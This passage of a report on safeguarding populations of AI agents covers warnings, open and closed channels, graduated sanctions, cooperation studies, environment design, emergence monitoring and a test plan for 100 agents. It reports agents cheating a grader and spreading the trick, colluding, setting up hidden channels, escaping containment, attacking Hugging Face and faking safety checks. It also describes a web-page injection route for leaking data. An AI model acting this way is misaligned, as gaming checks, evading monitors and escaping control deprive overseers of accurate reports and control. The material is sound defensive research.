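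The report also sorts safeguards by when they act. For example, in a group of agents that might spread a harmful shortcut, a message filter is a prevention control and a switch that pauses the group is a recovery control. A log of who sent what is a foundational control, because the other two rely on it. Assurance means testing whether these controls work.

### Changing how agents respond

The easiest safeguard to add is usually an instruction. It can lower an agent's conformity strength by making it less likely to follow a majority, or lower the reproduction number by making it less likely to accept a dubious message. The best evidence comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to such ideas.

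Instructions are less reliable when agents gain by ignoring them. *Agentic Microphysics* cites work in which telling LLM agents not to collude could fail when they benefited from colluding. Enforcing rules from outside while the agents ran could reduce collusion.

A suspicious agent also rejects good advice. Suppose a warning cuts the acceptance of false claims from 25% to 5%, but also cuts the acceptance of true corrections from 80% to 40%. If 50 out of 1,000 messages are false and the rest are true corrections, the warning prevents 10 mistakes and blocks 380 corrections. An engineer who tested the warning only with false claims would think it worked very well. Falling acceptance of true corrections is one sign that this kind of safeguard is failing. Another is that agents follow the warning except when ignoring it would help them finish a task.

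### Open and closed channels

Limiting which agents can communicate leaves fewer routes for a false claim or a tactic to spread. A study that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2026 suggests an alternative to cutting agents off from one another completely, which would be the obvious response to the Hugging Face attack.

According to The Indian Express, the researchers gave 100 agents mathematical conjectures to solve. The agents had an official message board, a shared library of knowledge and direct messaging. The rules barred them from fooling the program that graded their work.

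Within an hour, some agents started cheating when they reached harder problems, and their method spread through the shared library and direct messages. One agent found a trick that turned unsolved conjectures into trivially true statements, like answering a question about tomorrow's weather by proving that it will either rain or not rain.

As fewer unsolved conjectures remained, other agents began to object without any human telling them to. They checked fraudulent proofs, warned their peers in public and in private, organised boycotts, filed formal complaints and proposed fixes to the validation process. They did this through the same channels that had spread the cheat.

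Paglieri and colleagues argue that depriving agents of official channels encourages them to set up hidden ones. They recommend providing channels that agents will want to use and that people can monitor. OpenAI's experience supports the first claim, since some of its agents improvised channels during training when their official tool was switched off.

But a case study of one population can't show that open channels reduce cheating overall, because the same channels also helped the cheat spread. It also can't show how often agents would resist if they ran on another model or had a different task.

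The recommendation depends on how well warnings work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheating agent reaches ten others on an open board and 20% adopt the cheat, which gives a reproduction number of 2. If warnings on the board cut adoption by 60%, the number falls to 0.8 and the cheat dies out. If they cut it by only 20%, the number is 1.6. A hidden channel might reach only four agents, but if 35% of them adopt the cheat, perhaps because they went looking for one, the number is 1.4. That is worse than the open board with the stronger warnings but better than with the weaker ones. To find out whether official channels help, researchers would have to run several populations with them and several without.

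An engineer can also close particular channels. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* for systems of specialised agents with strict limits on what each can see and do. For example, no single agent should have all three of private data, access to untrusted web pages and unrestricted communication with the outside world, because an attacker could hide an instruction in a web page and have the agent send out the data. Hyland and colleagues accept that such systems will be less generally capable for the same computing power.

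Communication also takes time. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation in the game. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for a single piece of fertiliser. This is only an anecdote, but an organisation that adds complaints procedures and votes to its agents' work should measure how much work the agents still get done.

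Monitoring of a channel may be failing if agents stop sending messages on it but keep adopting the same unusual methods. The agents may have moved to a hidden channel, or copies of one model may be inventing the same method separately. An engineer can give the same tasks to copies that have no contact and check whether they also invent the method.

### Rewards and sanctions

Paglieri and colleagues also propose graduated sanctions, in which a first offence brings a small penalty and later offences bring larger ones. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found sanctions like these in communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations.

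One reason to start small is that accusations can be wrong. If five out of 100 agents cheat, and an auditor flags 80% of cheats and 5% of honest agents, it will flag about four cheats and five honest agents. An operator who shut down every flagged agent would therefore shut down more honest agents than cheats. If the first flag instead led only to a second, independent check with the same error rates, and the operator acted only on agents flagged twice, it would act against an average of about 3.2 cheats and 0.24 honest agents, so more than 90% would be cheats. But if both auditors are copies of one model, they may wrongly flag the same honest agents, in which case the second check adds little.

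Sanctions also need a lasting target. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's identity can be temporary, so threats such as dismissal or legal liability don't work on it as they do on people. An operator can instead reduce the permissions of an account that persists from task to task, or fine the agent's owner. If offences seem to fall while new accounts multiply, that is a sign the sanctions are failing.

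Other arrangements reward cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The players were six LLM setups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points. Without any of these arrangements, nearly all defected.

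In the first version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the second, players changed partners each round but could see a new partner's record. In the third, players could let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance what it would do. In the fourth, they could sign contracts that required payments for certain actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

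In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. With an 80% chance of another round after each round, a game lasts five rounds on average. If an agent's partner cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects, the agent earns 10 points on average by always cooperating and 7 by always defecting.

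A contract can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. If anyone who defects has to give the other player 2 points, an agent gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

The table shows average payoffs over all four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers ran 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics, in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

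| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Changing partners, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can in theory sustain full cooperation between selfish players, so the large differences in results come from how the models used them. The poor results for reputation are a warning to anyone who plans to rate agents the way online shops rate sellers. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They also cooperated less when given more information about past partners.

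Some models also did well at first but worse after selection. In the game about contributing to a common fund, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff with contracts when all models were equally common, but the second-lowest after selection. It may have earned its points from weaker partners that later disappeared. Similarly, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 across all the games with contracts at first, but 1.00 after selection. Full cooperation gives the highest possible total in every game, so any payoff above 1 comes at another player's expense. A developer who ranks models by their results against one fixed set of partners can therefore choose a model that will do badly once the others improve.

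The study has over 50,000 decisions but only three repeats of each combination of players, and its games enforced every contract automatically. Agents that trade on the open internet might break a contract or disagree about whether someone has. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a contract that fines any seller for cutting its price would benefit the sellers but harm their customers. The warning sign is that agents' payoffs rise while the people they serve do worse.

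More cooperation isn't always better, even for the agents involved. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) used an LLM to choose messages to persuade 80 simulated agents to cooperate. Without restrictions, 87% cooperated. Banning fear, exaggeration and misleading claims and limiting the agents' exposure to persuasion reduced cooperation to 77% but raised scores for autonomy and fairness. The agents were simple equations, and the autonomy score was defined to fall as exposure to persuasion rises, so limiting exposure raised it by definition. The study is still a good reason to report cooperation and its side effects separately, because a combined score depends on how its designers weight them.

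### Changing the mix of models

Using several models can make it less likely that all the agents fail together. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Ballestero and colleagues, who found that when agents had to give different answers, different models clashed less often than copies of one model.

Mixing different models can weaken a safeguard that needs every agent to take part. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate their choice to the mediator, even when they would have benefited. This is one reason mediators did worse than contracts at first but about as well after selection had removed most of the weaker models. Each model added to the group also needs its own tests.

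An engineer can check whether a mixture is working by counting how often the models fail the same tests. If two models each fail 10% of the tests and their failures are independent, both will fail about 1%. If both fail 6%, they share many weaknesses, and mixing them provides much less protection than it seems to.

### Designing the shared environment

Several researchers think safety work should focus more on the places where agents interact. *Agentic Microphysics* argues for this because engineers can sometimes prevent a harmful group pattern by changing the environment instead of the models. For instance, if agents mostly choose items near the top of a news feed, an attacker who controlled the ranking could steer a whole population. Showing each agent the items in a different random order would prevent this, but agents would also lose the benefit of a useful ranking.

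In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that the field should invest as much in the conditions and incentives that agents share as in aligning each family of models. They give the example of 100 fishing boats told by radio to turn back because of whales. Ninety obey, and the other ten return with a full catch. If nothing changes, fewer boats are likely to turn back next time. Laws, norms and reputations discourage people from ignoring such messages, but agents have few equivalents.

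A fine could change the result. If a catch is worth 100 and a patrol fines a third of the boats that ignore a warning, any fine above 300 makes turning back more profitable. This works only if somebody has the authority to run the patrol.

On the open internet, it is often unclear who that would be. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect an economy of AI agents to arise by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They propose designing one deliberately, for example with auctions to share out resources fairly. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that different institutions should hold different powers over agents, as they do in markets. His test for any such arrangement is whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

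The main objection to this approach is that capable agents may adapt to any fixed design, as they did to the moderator's deletions on the German wiki. Hyland and colleagues also favour designing institutions for agents, but warn that agents can respond to incentives strategically. Agents might collude or manipulate their reputations, or one agent might pose as many participants to gain more votes.

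People adapt too. In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight Dr Calum Imrie* (2026), Imrie, who studies the safety of robot swarms, gives the example of crewless ships. A human captain who distrusts such a ship may steer differently around it. The ship then reacts to the unusual steering, and traffic can change in ways that nobody tested.

This objection is a good reason to keep revising a design, but engineers should still design the environment, because agents will also adapt to an accidental one, and it will be harder to monitor. Some safeguards are also harder to get around than others. For example, keeping a password out of an agent's reach is more secure than relying on a reputation system, which the agent can learn to game. Even so, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was meant to contain them, so engineers should test every barrier by asking capable agents to get past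 it.

### Monitoring for emergence

Monitoring is the last safeguard, for problems the others miss. One option is to track a measure of emergence, such as Riedl and Rosas's score. A sudden rise could mean that agents have begun to coordinate in a new way.

Imrie cautions that no existing method predicts which behaviour will emerge from a self-organising system. He suggests using measures of emergence as a signal to start an investigation, and is interested in building them into the monitoring of deployed systems. His caution is compatible with the successful predictions about conformity, because De Marzo and colleagues chose the opinions beforehand and then predicted which ones a group would get stuck on. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, attacked Hugging Face without having been given a list of options that included such an attack.

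Even an accurate monitor can produce too many alarms. One that calculates a score every hour, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, produces about 88 false alarms a year. If two real problems occur and the monitor catches both, only two of its 90 alarms are real, and the staff may have stopped paying attention before those two occur. An operator can reduce the burden by running a simple automatic check after each alarm to see, for example, whether many agents have recently started using the same file or website.

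A measure of emergence can also miss harm, because agents that all read the same faulty instructions can do great damage without coordinating. And a high score may be a good sign, since a team that divides its work well should also have one.

A monitor is useful only if someone acts on its alerts. OpenAI had early signs of the agents' message board but missed their significance. Monitoring is most clearly failing when users or outsiders discover problems first. To avoid OpenAI's mistake, an operator should decide in advance how to respond to each alarm and who can pause the agents without asking for permission.

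### A test plan for 100 agents

Suppose a company has 100 agents that maintain its software and share a message board. Each agent should run a safety check before it changes anything, but the company worries that agents will learn to record the check as passed without running it. The proposed safeguard is an auditor that repeats a random 10% of the checks. After an agent's first faked check, the auditor repeats all its other checks. After the second, the agent loses permission to change the software. With 10% sampling, the auditor has an 88% chance of catching at least one fake by an agent that fakes 20 checks. (The company, its results and its limits are invented.)

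The company builds a sealed copy of the system, with no internet access or customer data and with logs that the agents can't edit. It then runs the 100 agents 20 times without the safeguard to get a baseline. On average, five agents fake a check in each run, and no run has more than eight that do.

The next step is a perturbation, a deliberate change made to see how the group reacts. The company gives some agents a note that explains how to fake the check. It tries this with one, five and 20 agents, in five runs each. Faking dies out when one or five agents have the note, but often spreads to most of the group when 20 do. There is probably a tipping point between five and 20 agents. In the main test, the company therefore gives the note to 20 agents and removes those agents halfway through, to see whether the other 80 recover.

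Before the main test, the company writes down its limits. Otherwise, after seeing 17 agents fake a check, someone could easily argue that 20 would be acceptable.

| What the company measures | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agents still faking checks at the end of a run | No more than 15 of the remaining 80 |
| Useful tips that agents adopt from one another | At least 80% of the baseline |
| Work finished | At least 90% of the baseline |
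| Alarm for faked checks | Sounds before 15 agents are faking them |
| False alarms | In no more than 1 of the 20 baseline runs |

The second and third limits would reveal a safeguard that works only because agents have stopped helping one another or doing much work.

To find out whether the safeguard helps, the company does 20 runs with it and 20 without. Each run counts as one observation. Suppose 12 runs exceed the first limit without the safeguard and three exceed it with the safeguard. If the safeguard had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise less than 1% of the time, so the safeguard probably helps. But three failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 40%, which is far too high for a system the company relies on.

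The company improves the safeguard and then tests it, looking for strong evidence that fewer than 5% of runs will fail. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 runs without a failure would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 clean runs would be enough. But a safeguard that fails in 1% of runs would have only a 55% chance of passing this test. If the company instead does 93 runs and allows one failure, that chance rises to 76%, while a safeguard that fails in 5% or more of runs still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

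The company has to choose one of these rules and keep to it. If it accepted the safeguard after 59 clean runs and otherwise continued to 93, a system with a 5% failure rate would pass about 7.5% of the time. With the 93-run test, the plan takes 168 runs, or 16,800 agents, not counting repeats after the company improves the safeguard.

The series ends at the second failed run, and the company has to change the safeguard before starting another. An individual run ends automatically if any agent gets outside the sealed copy, uses login details it shouldn't have or alters the logs. The switch stops all 100 agents and any waiting to start. It also saves a copy of the message board for investigators and clears the original, so that the next group of agents doesn't find the same notes.

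If the safeguard passes, the company introduces it with 10 agents, then 30, then 100, because behaviour can change with group size. It repeats the test whenever it changes the model, instructions or tools. It also keeps the auditor running, partly because agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. If the auditor finds that agents fake 1% of checks in the sealed copy but 6% in real work, the company can no longer rely on the test results.
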